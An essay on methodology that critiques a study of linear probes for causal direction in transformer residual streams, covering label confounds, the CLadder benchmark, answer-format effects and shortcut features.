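# Linear probes for causal direction in transformer residual streams: accuracy, layer choice and shortcut features

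## What a probe for causal direction measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network. If it correctly predicts some property of the input on examples outside its training set, the activations carry that property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image classifiers. It is now a common tool for studying language models, although *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the approach, covers its shortcomings as fully as its promises.

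Causal direction, meaning which of two events described in a text causes the other (smoking or lung cancer, for example), is a fairly new target for probes. Language models get many yes/no questions about causes wrong, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to work out the direction or worked it out and then answered something else. Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that models often work out the direction but still answer wrongly. They tested open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions whose evidence contradicts everyday belief. On these questions, their probe was right about 97% of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right about half the time.

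How much we can conclude from this gap depends on which features the probe learned to use. The question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" has a word order, a vocabulary and a fixed format as well as causal content, and a probe can score well by using any of these that correlates with the label.

### The residual stream and the last prompt token

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $t$ after $\ell$ blocks. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one block computes

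$$u_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(u_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the vector rather than replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore treat the running vector as a "residual stream", the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They also point out that no coordinate of the stream is special, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to look for causal direction in a single coordinate, so a probe takes a weighted sum of all of them.

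In these models, each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. This is called "causal attention", but the term has nothing to do with causes in the text. The last token of the prompt is therefore the only one whose state can depend on every other token. For example, a prompt might tell a story about two events and end with a question and the word "Answer:". After some blocks, the vector at the final colon can reflect both events, their relation in the story and the order in which the question names them. At layer 0, the vector holds only the embedding of the colon, so if all prompts end in a colon, a probe there can do no better than chance.

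The model's own answer comes from the same token position as the probe's. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last layer's vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, including "Yes" and "No". Ding and Zhang can therefore compare the probe's answer with the model's answer from a single run.

The embedding is usually called layer 0, and the state after $k$ blocks layer $k$. Ding and Zhang follow this numbering when they sweep the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks. In their intervention experiments on the same model, however, "layer 27" is the last block, so they seem to count blocks from zero there, and the state they alter would be layer 28 in the sweep.

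### Fitting the probe

Alain and Bengio wrote their probe for any number of classes. With two classes it reduces to logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe predicts the positive label when $w^\top h + b$ is above zero, where $h$ is the stored activation, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is a constant. The weight vector $w$, or probe vector, is a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

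To fit $w$ and $b$, one gives each training example a sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ according to its label, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\big).$$

The sum penalises wrong and low-confidence predictions. The squared length of $w$ is a regularisation term that keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two (Ding and Zhang use $C=1$). The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

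Regularisation matters because the probe has far fewer training examples than input coordinates. In one of their tests, Ding and Zhang train the probe on 160 prompts, while each activation in a model of this size has several thousand coordinates. A linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly when there are more coordinates than examples, even if the labels are random, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode causal direction.

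A probe is usually scored on examples it was not fitted on. A researcher collects prompts with known labels, runs each one through the frozen model, and stores the last-token vector at one or more layers. The researcher then splits the prompts into a training set and a test set, fits the probe on the first, and counts its correct predictions on the second, often rotating the sets so that every prompt is tested once.

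The data should be split into training and test sets by item, meaning a story together with all the questions about it. If an item is divided between the sets, the score partly reflects recognition of a particular story, which raises accuracy where related prompts share a label and lowers it where their labels are opposite. Ding and Zhang keep each prompt and its flipped partner in the same set. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of models that take images as well as text, similarly keeps all questions about one picture together.

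What does the resulting number measure? Hardly the amount of information, since the story is in the prompt and a reader could work out the direction from the words alone. Alain and Bengio make this point with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code: the code contains at least as much information, but only the picture is of any use to a person in a hurry. Processing cannot add information about the input, and yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed. The network had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. (A single token position in a transformer can also gain information outright, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.)

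A probe is like a thermometer in that it takes a reading without changing what it measures, since the model's weights stay fixed. The comparison is weaker for the probe itself, which learns its scale from labels that the researcher supplies. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) lists among the method's open problems that accuracy depends both on what the model encodes and on what the probe can learn from its supervision.

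### Three labels under one name

So the choice of label matters. A prompt might reverse common belief by describing an imaginary world where lung cancer makes people take up smoking and smoking does nothing to the lungs. "Causal direction" could then mean at least three things: the direction in the story (cancer to smoking), the direction everyday knowledge suggests (smoking to cancer), or the form of the question alone, which is either forward ("does $c$ cause $e$?") or reverse ("does $e$ cause $c$?"). If $c$ is smoking and $e$ is lung cancer, the labels are as follows, with an ordinary story for comparison.

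| Story in the prompt | Question | Answer from the story | Answer from everyday belief | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking brings on lung cancer | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Yes | Yes | forward |
| Smoking brings on lung cancer | Does lung cancer cause smoking? | No | No | reverse |
| Lung cancer brings on smoking | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | No | Yes | forward |
| Lung cancer brings on smoking | Does lung cancer cause smoking? | Yes | No | reverse |

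All three labels agree for the ordinary story, so a probe trained only on such stories could learn any of them and be equally accurate on more stories of the same kind. In the reversed story, the text label differs from the everyday belief label, but the belief and format labels still agree in all four rows.

That last coincidence comes from fixing smoking as $c$. If $c$ instead stands for whichever event the story makes the cause, the forward question about the reversed story becomes "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" and its correct answer is Yes. Question format then agrees with the story's answer in every row, so a probe that detects only format would get a perfect score. At least some of Ding and Zhang's tests are set up this way. When they compare ways of asking for the answer, the correct answer to the forward question on their belief-contradicting items is always Yes. They also concede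 in their limitations section that question format partly confounds the label in their main experiment.

Their running example, a world in which smoking *prevents* lung cancer, adds a further ambiguity. The causal arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, and only the sign of the effect has changed. A probe that could distinguish "causes" from "prevents" would handle this example without any information about which event acts on which.

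### CLadder and CounterBench

Most of the items come from CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Each question comes with a formal causal model, which a program uses to compute the correct answer. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, counts 10,112 questions at three levels of difficulty: 3,160 about statistical association, 3,160 about the effects of an intervention, and 3,792 about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different.

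The questions also differ in how they relate to everyday belief, and this is the division that matters for probing. Commonsense items use ordinary relations from the literature on causality. Nonsense items replace every variable with an invented word, so a prompt may state that "zory affects gwet". According to Vamosi, the designers made anti-commonsense items by replacing one variable at random with an unrelated concept, which gives statements such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits".

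This conflict is weaker than the smoking example suggests. People ordinarily believe that tar deposits and ear shape are unrelated, not that tar deposits shape the ear, so someone relying on that belief would answer No to both the forward and the reverse question. The story contradicts the belief only on the question whose correct answer is Yes. Ding and Zhang describe the evidence in these items as pointing the opposite way from common sense, which is an overstatement if Vamosi's description of the items is accurate.

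Anti-commonsense items are still a useful test. Ding and Zhang fit their main probe only on commonsense items, where belief and story agree, and then test it on anti-commonsense ones. A probe that had learned to read everyday belief should do badly on the anti-commonsense items, but theirs did not. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) rates CLadder as perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark of its time, but warns that a model may still supply a direction from prior knowledge, which is why such a test is necessary. CLadder's prompts begin by asking the model to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world, but the model may not follow that instruction.

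A CLadder question can also concern two variables with no causal link in either direction. Vamosi gives a case in which talent and effort both raise the chance of admission to an elite institution. Among admitted students, talent and effort correlate at −0.66, but neither causes the other, so the right answer is No for both directions. A label with only two values, forward arrow or backward arrow, cannot represent such a pair.

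The other benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,200 counterfactual questions of five types about events with invented names such as "Ziklo". A typical prompt gives a chain (X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on to Y) and asks whether Y would occur without X. Each story contains five to nine events, and exactly half of the correct answers within each type are Yes. People have no common beliefs about these invented events, so a probe could be detecting the story's causal direction or the question format.

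*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some questions in both benchmarks are semantically ambiguous and that some CLadder items lack conditions needed to solve them. Dai, Liu and colleagues were promoting their own dataset, so they had a stake in the comparison. These flaws probably matter little for probing, because scattered errors in the answer key would lower a probe's accuracy, and the results that need explaining are high accuracies.

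### When an activation "encodes" the direction

Ding and Zhang define "encode" precisely in terms of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in what changes the correct label. In their general definition, the change is a word or two, such as "vaccinated" to "not vaccinated". In their experiments, a pair usually consists of the forward question and the reverse question about the same story.

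For each pair of activations from the commonsense items, they subtract one activation from the other. They then apply a singular value decomposition to these differences to extract the few vectors along which the pairs differ most. They also build two controls of the same shape. For the sham control they repeat the procedure on nonsense items, and for the random control they draw the same number of vectors at random.

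An activation encodes the answer, in their sense, if all of the following hold on an ordinary run of the frozen model:

- the linear readout recovers the answer that the evidence supports;
- on the other half of the minimal pair, the same readout gives the opposite answer;
- the sham and random controls stay at chance on both tests.

They add that this is a narrow claim about hidden states and outputs, and does not amount to human-style understanding.

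Requiring the readout to flip between the forward and reverse questions rules out a probe that responds only to which words are present, because both questions contain the same words and such a probe would answer them alike. But swapping the two events changes the question's word order as well as its answer, so a detector of question format also flips. Ding and Zhang therefore go too far in concluding that a readout that flips is tracking causal direction and not wording.

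The random control disposes of the worry that any vector whatever would do. I find the sham control harder to interpret.

A nonsense story can state a causal direction as clearly as a real one, as in "zory affects gwet". If a model represented causal direction in a general way, a probe built on nonsense items should also work on real ones. If this sham control performed at chance, that would suggest that the feature depends on familiar vocabulary, which is a less interesting finding than an abstract representation of causal direction.

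### Decodable, causal, used

Discussions of probes often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the label is decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it on held-out items better than a suitable baseline does. A stronger claim is that the probe decodes causal direction rather than a shortcut feature, such as word order, that predicts the label equally well in the data. The strongest is that the model uses the decoded feature when producing its answer.

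Information is often easy to decode from a network's activations, even if the task doesn't require it or the network is untrained. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked image-reading models whether a certain object was in a picture, and could then predict details irrelevant to the question, such as the colours of background objects, from the residual stream with near-ceiling accuracy. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. The causal direction in a short story is therefore very likely to be decodable somewhere in a large language model.

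Establishing the stronger claim about what the feature is requires questions on which the shortcut and the causal direction predict different labels. More held-out items from the same templates cannot establish it, because they contain the shortcut too. Showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention that changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Even a successful intervention does not show what the feature is, since a model may well rely on word order when it answers, and removing a word-order feature would then also change its answers.

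*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The first two correspond closely to decodability and use. The paper rejects the third, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a particular task. *Use and usability* (2026) raises a different difficulty with the third criterion, that nothing counts as a misrepresentation without an assumption about the task or about what format is usable. For example, a readout of "smoking causes cancer" is wrong about the reversed smoking story but correct as a report of everyday belief, and the activation alone cannot settle which of the two it was supposed to represent.

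The vocabulary of interpretability research adds to the confusion, because a "causal direction" there is often a vector in activation space that changes the model's output when added or removed. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses "causal probing" in a related sense, for tests of whether manipulating a hidden state changes a linguistic property. In Jin and Rinard's "latent causal probing", the causes are those that generated the training text. Ding and Zhang use "direction" for both the arrow between two events and the vector they extract. A vector that controls the politeness of a reply is causal in the interpretability sense even though no cause or effect appears in the text. Conversely, a probe could perfectly identify which event causes which from a vector that has no influence on the model's answer.

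## Accuracy on held-out questions

Ding and Zhang's main experiment tests the weakest of these claims, that a probe can decode causal direction on held-out items, and compares the probe's answers with the model's own. The probe accuracies look reliable, but the comparison is much less so because the probe and the model were probably answering different questions.

### Probe accuracy and Yes/No accuracy

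Ding and Zhang tested nine instruction-tuned models: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, plus Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They fitted the probes on commonsense items only, then tested them on 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder. They took the model's own answer to be whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher next-token probability.

| Model | Probe layer | Probe accuracy (95% interval) | Yes/No accuracy (95% interval) | Share of Yes answers |
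|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16 | 0.969 (0.94–0.99) | 0.350 (0.25–0.46) | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 | 0.994 (0.98–1.00) | 0.475 (0.36–0.59) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 0.988 (0.97–1.00) | 0.463 (0.35–0.58) | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.994 (0.98–1.00) | 0.500 (0.39–0.63) | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 0.994 (0.98–1.00) | 0.525 (0.41–0.64) | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 0.994 (0.98–1.00) | 0.487 (0.38–0.60) | 18.8% |
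| Qwen2.5-72B | 32 | 1.000 (0.99–1.00) | 0.500 (0.39–0.61) | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.981 (0.96–1.00) | 0.487 (0.38–0.60) | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 0.975 (0.95–0.99) | 0.475 (0.36–0.59) | 100% |

The last column comes from a second table in the paper's appendix, where the accuracies for the same models differ from these by up to 0.025. The paper also reports results for the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, which are not instruction-tuned. The probes scored 0.994 and 1.000 on these models, while the models' own answers scored 0.512 in both cases, so instruction tuning does not explain the gap.

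The intervals come from resampling the items 1,000 times, except for the two largest models. Ding and Zhang had not kept the item-level results for those, so they used interval widths from the 7B and 14B models. Resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few errors. For one error in 160, the Wilson formula gives a lower limit of about 0.965 rather than 0.98. These problems are minor compared with the difference, which is at least 0.47 in every model. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference either, since probes at layers 8 and 16 all reached at least 0.919, and probes trained on random labels did far worse.

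Ding and Zhang's probe is already right 97% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters, which suggests that its label is easy to predict. They stress that the probe's accuracy rises with model size while the model's own accuracy does not, but the probe's accuracy can rise by only about three percentage points from there.

### The logit lens

Ding and Zhang used the logit lens to check whether a model reaches the right answer in its middle layers and loses it later. This method applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and reads off the scores for "Yes" and "No". They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on Yes items and the accuracy on No items. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

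At each model's best layer, the logit lens scored between 0.500 and 0.583. Ding and Zhang conclude that the probe detects something the model's output pipeline does not yet treat as an answer.

This test is not enough to support that conclusion. It uses the logit lens only to see which of the two tokens scores higher. If "Yes" beat "No" on every item, but by a wider margin when Yes is correct, the vector would contain the answer along the direction that the unembedding uses, but the balanced accuracy would still be 0.5.

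Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The AUC is the chance that a random valid item scores above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. The difference between the model's YES and NO scores, which needs no probe or training, had an AUC of 0.887. The differences were all positive and centred 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold where the answer would change. Moving that threshold, a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

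For the 4B and 8B models in the same family, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to about 0.01. Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that most "hidden knowledge" of this sort is not hidden, because anyone with access to the output probabilities can recover it. They count a verdict as concealed only when it can be recovered with a probe but not from the score difference. Accuracies based only on the winning token, like those in the table above, cannot be used to tell concealed verdicts from those recoverable from the score difference.

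### Constant answers

Two of the nine models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, also answered Yes to every question. Yes was correct for 38 of the 80 questions, so each model scored 0.475. These two scores are counterexamples to Ding and Zhang's argument that blindly answering Yes would not produce accuracies of 0.35 to 0.53.

The other models did little better than a content-blind answerer. A model that answers Yes at a rate $q$, regardless of the question, has an expected accuracy of

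$$0.475\,q + 0.525\,(1-q) = 0.525 - 0.05\,q,$$

which always lies between 0.475 and 0.525. Apart from the smallest model, which did worse than guessing, every model in the table is within about three questions of the value that this formula predicts from its share of Yes answers. The models' answers on this test therefore contained almost no information about the correct ones, in either direction.

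This fits badly with the claim that the models fall back on common sense. If the stories contradicted everyday belief, a model relying on common sense would be wrong nearly every time, not half the time. If the stories only link unrelated things, such a model should mostly answer No, but seven of the nine models answered Yes at least 70% of the time.

The commonsense items provide a better check. On these items belief and story agree, so a model relying on belief should do well. Ding and Zhang report in an appendix that Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.537 on them, against 0.500 on the anti-commonsense items. Each set has 80 questions, so the scores differ by only three questions, which could easily be due to chance. The cause of the model's errors on the anti-commonsense items therefore affects the commonsense items almost as much.

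### The two scores use different labels

The accuracies in the table show that the probe and the model were not evaluated on the same test. The model's Yes/No accuracies are all multiples of 1/80, as they must be with 80 items (0.350 is 28/80, and 0.525 is 42/80). But the probe's accuracy of 0.994 would require 79.5 correct answers out of 80. It is 159/160, just as 0.969 is 155/160 and 0.981 is 157/160.

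The probe's test set therefore had 160 rows. This is supported by an appendix that describes the commonsense set as 80 forward and 80 reverse questions and lists 320 rows for the commonsense and anti-commonsense sets together. In the headline comparison, "80 items" refers to 160 questions for the probe and 80 for the model.

Unequal test sets would not matter if both scores used the same label. The answer-format experiments use the same 80 items as the main experiment, and in them the correct answer to "does $c$ cause $e$?" is always Yes. In the main experiment, Yes is correct for only 38 of the 80 items, so that experiment must have scored the model on a different question.

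The model's answers are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the questions in the main experiment, but to only about 19% of the "does $c$ cause $e$?" questions on the same items. The most likely explanation is that the Yes/No accuracy comes from CLadder's original questions, whereas the probe's label is forward or reverse.

CLadder's original questions can be much harder than identifying a causal arrow. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), a study of how much models depend on familiar variable names, includes one about a drug trial. Among patients not assigned the treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the treatment, the figures are 76% and 8%. The task is to determine whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol.

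If the treatment affects cholesterol only through the sisters, one can estimate the effect by dividing one change by the other:

$$\frac{0.76-0.71}{0.08-0.48} = \frac{0.05}{-0.40} = -0.125.$$

Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol, so the answer is No. But having a sister is still the cause and cholesterol the effect, so a question that asks about them in that order would be a forward question. A probe could classify it correctly without using any of the four percentages.

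Language models are poor at causal questions even when no prior belief conflicts with the correct answer. Yu and Zhou tested models on 500 questions about interventions from CLadder's commonsense subset. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.8%, Mistral-7B 58.4% and Qwen2.5-72B 68.2%, and nine models with at least 70 billion parameters averaged 64.2%. On questions about statistical association, the five smaller models averaged 50.8%.

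The same study also found that when the variables had nonsense names, Qwen2.5-7B answered No to every intervention question and Mistral-7B answered Yes to 92% of them. These models would therefore probably score near 0.5 on a set of 80 CLadder questions even if they did not encode correct answers that they fail to output.

It is hard to believe that the probe predicts CLadder's own answer, and the opposite answer on reverse questions. This would make the comparison valid, and the 160 labels would still divide evenly. But a model with half a billion parameters would have to solve problems like the one about sisters in its first 16 blocks and make the results linearly readable 97% of the time, when much larger models do badly on these problems.

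Ding and Zhang's own illustration shows how easily the two labels get mixed up. In their introduction's example of a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, Qwen2.5-7B outputs No and the probe outputs Yes. In the figure illustrating this kind of item, the outputs are reversed. If the question in the introduction was whether smoking causes lung cancer, the model's answer was correct, and the probe had detected only that the question was forward.

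They admit that question format partly confounds the direction label, and now say that the claim that the probe reads causal direction should rest on a separate set of controlled questions, not on the main probe alone. That is fair for the claim about the probe, but it doesn't help the comparison with the output, because the models also answered most of those questions correctly.

### Changing the answer format

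Ding and Zhang locate the failure in the ordinary Yes/No answer, and their evidence is a series of prompts that share a story and differ in how they ask for the answer. The "real cause" format is a Yes/No question that adds the word "real". The arrow and A/B formats ask which of two arrows is correct, $c \to e$ or $e \to c$. These are the accuracies on the anti-commonsense items:

| Format | Choice offered | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
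|---|---|---|---|
| Real cause | Yes or No | 0.113 | 0.237 |
| Plain cause | Yes or No | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Bridge | the two arrows, free-form answer | 0.588 | 0.887 |
| Arrow | the two arrows | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| A/B edge | the two arrows, labelled A and B | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The range is enormous for a single model on a single set of stories. Qwen2.5-7B almost always picks the right arrow, and yet it usually denies that $c$ causes $e$. It is often confident in the denial: on 41% of the items it gave one of the two tokens about 98% of the probability or more, and the average probability of Yes was only 0.20. (The accuracy on the plain question varies somewhat between their appendices, from 0.175 to 0.263, presumably because of small differences in the prompts.)

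The questions at the top and bottom of the table differ in what they assume as well as in format. "Does $c$ cause $e$?" asks whether a causal link exists, and No is a possible answer when the two events are unrelated. The A/B question assumes a link exists and asks only which way it runs. Everyday belief gives no reason to prefer either direction between ear shape and tar deposits, so it doesn't conflict with the story.

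In a second experiment, Ding and Zhang kept the question "does $c$ cause $e$?" and varied only the form of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.19 with Yes/No, 0.325 with True/False, 0.288 with the Chinese words for yes and no, and about 0.375 when option A was "Yes, $c$ causes $e$" and option B was "No, $c$ does not cause $e$". Switching from Yes/No to A/B gained about 19 points with the question unchanged, compared with over 70 points when the question changed too. Most of the improvement seems to come from changing the question, which weakens the case that the verbal answer is the weak point.

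The scoring also has a simpler problem, which is that the correct answer is the first option in every format (Yes, True or A). In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, separately varying the answer word, the printed order of the options and the verdict that each option stood for. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. When the correct answer is always Yes and always comes first, these effects cannot be separated from understanding.

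A fixed preference for the letter A cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A on only about 37% of items in the reworded Yes/No question. It might still favour A when the options are two arrows. Villuri and colleagues found that the choice of letters can badly distort results. When they told Qwen3-4B to answer B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the AUC of its scores fell to 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning that invalid conclusions almost always scored higher than valid ones. Printing the arrows in both orders would have shown whether Qwen2.5-7B favoured A in Ding and Zhang's test.

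The same weakness affects Ding and Zhang's attempts to improve the Yes/No answers. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the "real cause" question from 0.113 to 0.787, and taking a vote over several sampled answers raised it to 0.825. Ding and Zhang suspect that the examples taught the model a general rule. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, however, four worked examples raised accuracy from 50% to 82% mainly by moving the threshold between YES and NO, while the ranking of the items stayed largely the same. If every correct answer is Yes, a model that simply answers Yes more often will score higher, as will one that reasons better. Reverse questions, where No is correct, would distinguish the two.

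Ding and Zhang may have found a misplaced threshold and dismissed it. They tried to recalibrate the Yes/No scores of Qwen2.5-7B with temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two scores by a constant, so it can never change the answer. Platt scaling also fits a new threshold, and the one it found, at a log-odds of about −6.15, separated the calibration items perfectly.

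They call this result degenerate. But if the calibration items included both forward and reverse questions, the result means that the model's own output scores separated the two without error and only the cut-off was misplaced.

### Does the model know more than it answers?

Ding and Zhang interpret the gap between probe accuracy and the Yes/No score as evidence that the model computes the causal direction, but something in the step from hidden state to words prevents it from answering accordingly. A rival interpretation is that the two scores measure different tasks, since the probe distinguishes forward from reverse questions while the Yes/No score measures performance on problems that need calculation.

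Both the arithmetic and the format experiments favour the alternative interpretation of the headline gap of about 0.5. In the format experiments, the model does about as well as the probe on the A/B question, which is the closest to what the probe was trained on.

A smaller remaining puzzle is that Qwen2.5-7B picks the arrow $c \to e$ for a story and then denies, for the same story, that $c$ causes $e$. This looks like the sort of inconsistency that Ding and Zhang have in mind, although it is visible in the model's answers without a probe. It also has more mundane explanations.

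The model may read "does $c$ cause $e$?" as a question about the real world, where ear shape has no effect on the lungs. The wording "is $c$ a real cause of $e$?" makes this reading more likely. No is also a sensible answer if $e$ is less likely in the story when $c$ happens, though it is wrong according to the answer key. There could be many such stories, since CLadder's own answer to its question is No for 42 of the 80 items. The larger model does much better on the plain question (0.688 against 0.263), which is also evidence against the claim that scale does not improve the spoken answer.

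Results from other tasks support the broader idea that models encode more than they express, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap much like Ding and Zhang's. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model flagged only 45% of the hazards in its replies. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 53 points.

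These are different measures. The model also correctly passed 84% of the harmless messages, which makes its overall accuracy about 70%. The probe may also have had a shortcut, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message would have an AUC of about 83%.

Scoring a probe and the model against the same labels gives a better idea of how large the accuracy gap between them usually is. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) did this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, using the same questions for the model and for probes trained to predict the correct option. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's advantage ranged from −0.3 to 21.3 percentage points over eleven benchmarks. It exceeded about 5 points only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions,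 and on a benchmark of age stereotypes.

Those two exceptions slightly support Ding and Zhang, because both involve a tempting wrong answer. A gap of 10 or 20 points on stories that conflict with belief would therefore not be surprising, but a gap of 50 points would be more than twice the largest that Park and colleagues found for this model.

Two other studies support the idea that a model can encode one verdict and output another. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a math problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The two probe vectors were fairly distinct, with cosine similarities of 0.26 to 0.65 across seven models.

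When a prompt hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, only the probe for the model's stated verdict changed its prediction in 19% to 35% of cases, and only the probe for actual solvability did in 7% to 18%. However, the probes for actual solvability had AUCs between 0.655 and 0.872, and were much less accurate than Ding and Zhang's.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own classification of what abilities a query requires, using the same three labels for both. The probe alone got all three right on 29.6% of queries, and the model's answer alone on 3.6%. The shared labels make this gap harder to dismiss, but the probe learned the labelling scheme from a training set and the model saw only four examples, which may account for some of the difference.

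Two tests using data that Ding and Zhang say they have released could decide between the two readings. The first would train a probe on CLadder's own Yes/No answers to its original questions. If models compute those answers but don't output them, the probe should stay near 0.97 on the anti-commonsense items. If the rival reading is right, it should fall close to the models' own accuracy. The second would ask the model "does $c$ cause $e$?" and "does $e$ cause $c$?" for each of the 80 stories and check whether the score for Yes, relative to No, is higher on the forward question. A model that ranked nearly all the pairs correctly would already have the causal direction in its output scores, whichever word it printed.

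## Surface cues that can pass for causal direction

Ding and Zhang's probe could be near-perfectly accurate because it uses causal direction, question format or any other cue that correlates with both. Fitting the probe doesn't reveal which cue it uses, because fitting only minimises prediction error on the training data.

### Why a probe learns a shortcut

A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that only two coordinates of an activation matter. Let $y=\pm1$ be the causal direction and $s=\pm1$ a shortcut, such as whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story. The activation holds

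$$h_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = 2s + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The real feature has strength 1 and the shortcut strength 2. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements on any model.)

Suppose first that $s=y$ in every training item. Because the noise has the same variance in both coordinates, the best weights are proportional to the strengths, so the probe computes $h_1+2h_2$. On new items where $s=y$, this sum is $5y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so the probe is right with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)\approx0.987$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

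If the shortcut always disagrees with the label at test time, the sum becomes $y-4y=-3y$ plus the same noise, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)\approx0.09$. If the shortcut is random, it agrees with the label on half the items, and accuracy is about 0.54.

If the training data are balanced, so that the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, the shortcut carries no information about the label and its best weight is zero. The probe then uses $h_1$ alone, and its accuracy is $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$ however often the shortcut agrees with the label in the test data.

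| Training data | Test: shortcut agrees | Test: shortcut random | Test: shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut always agrees | 0.987 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Shortcut agrees in 90% of items | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut agrees in half the items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The probe with the highest score in the first column is the worst guide to causal direction. A probe that read only the shortcut, $h_2$, would score 0.977 in that column, so the real feature adds just one percentage point. These figures are within the range that Ding and Zhang report for their nine models. A few counterexamples help a good deal. In the middle row, for a probe fitted by least squares, making 10% of the examples counterexamples reduces the weight on the shortcut from twice the weight on the real feature to about two thirds of it.

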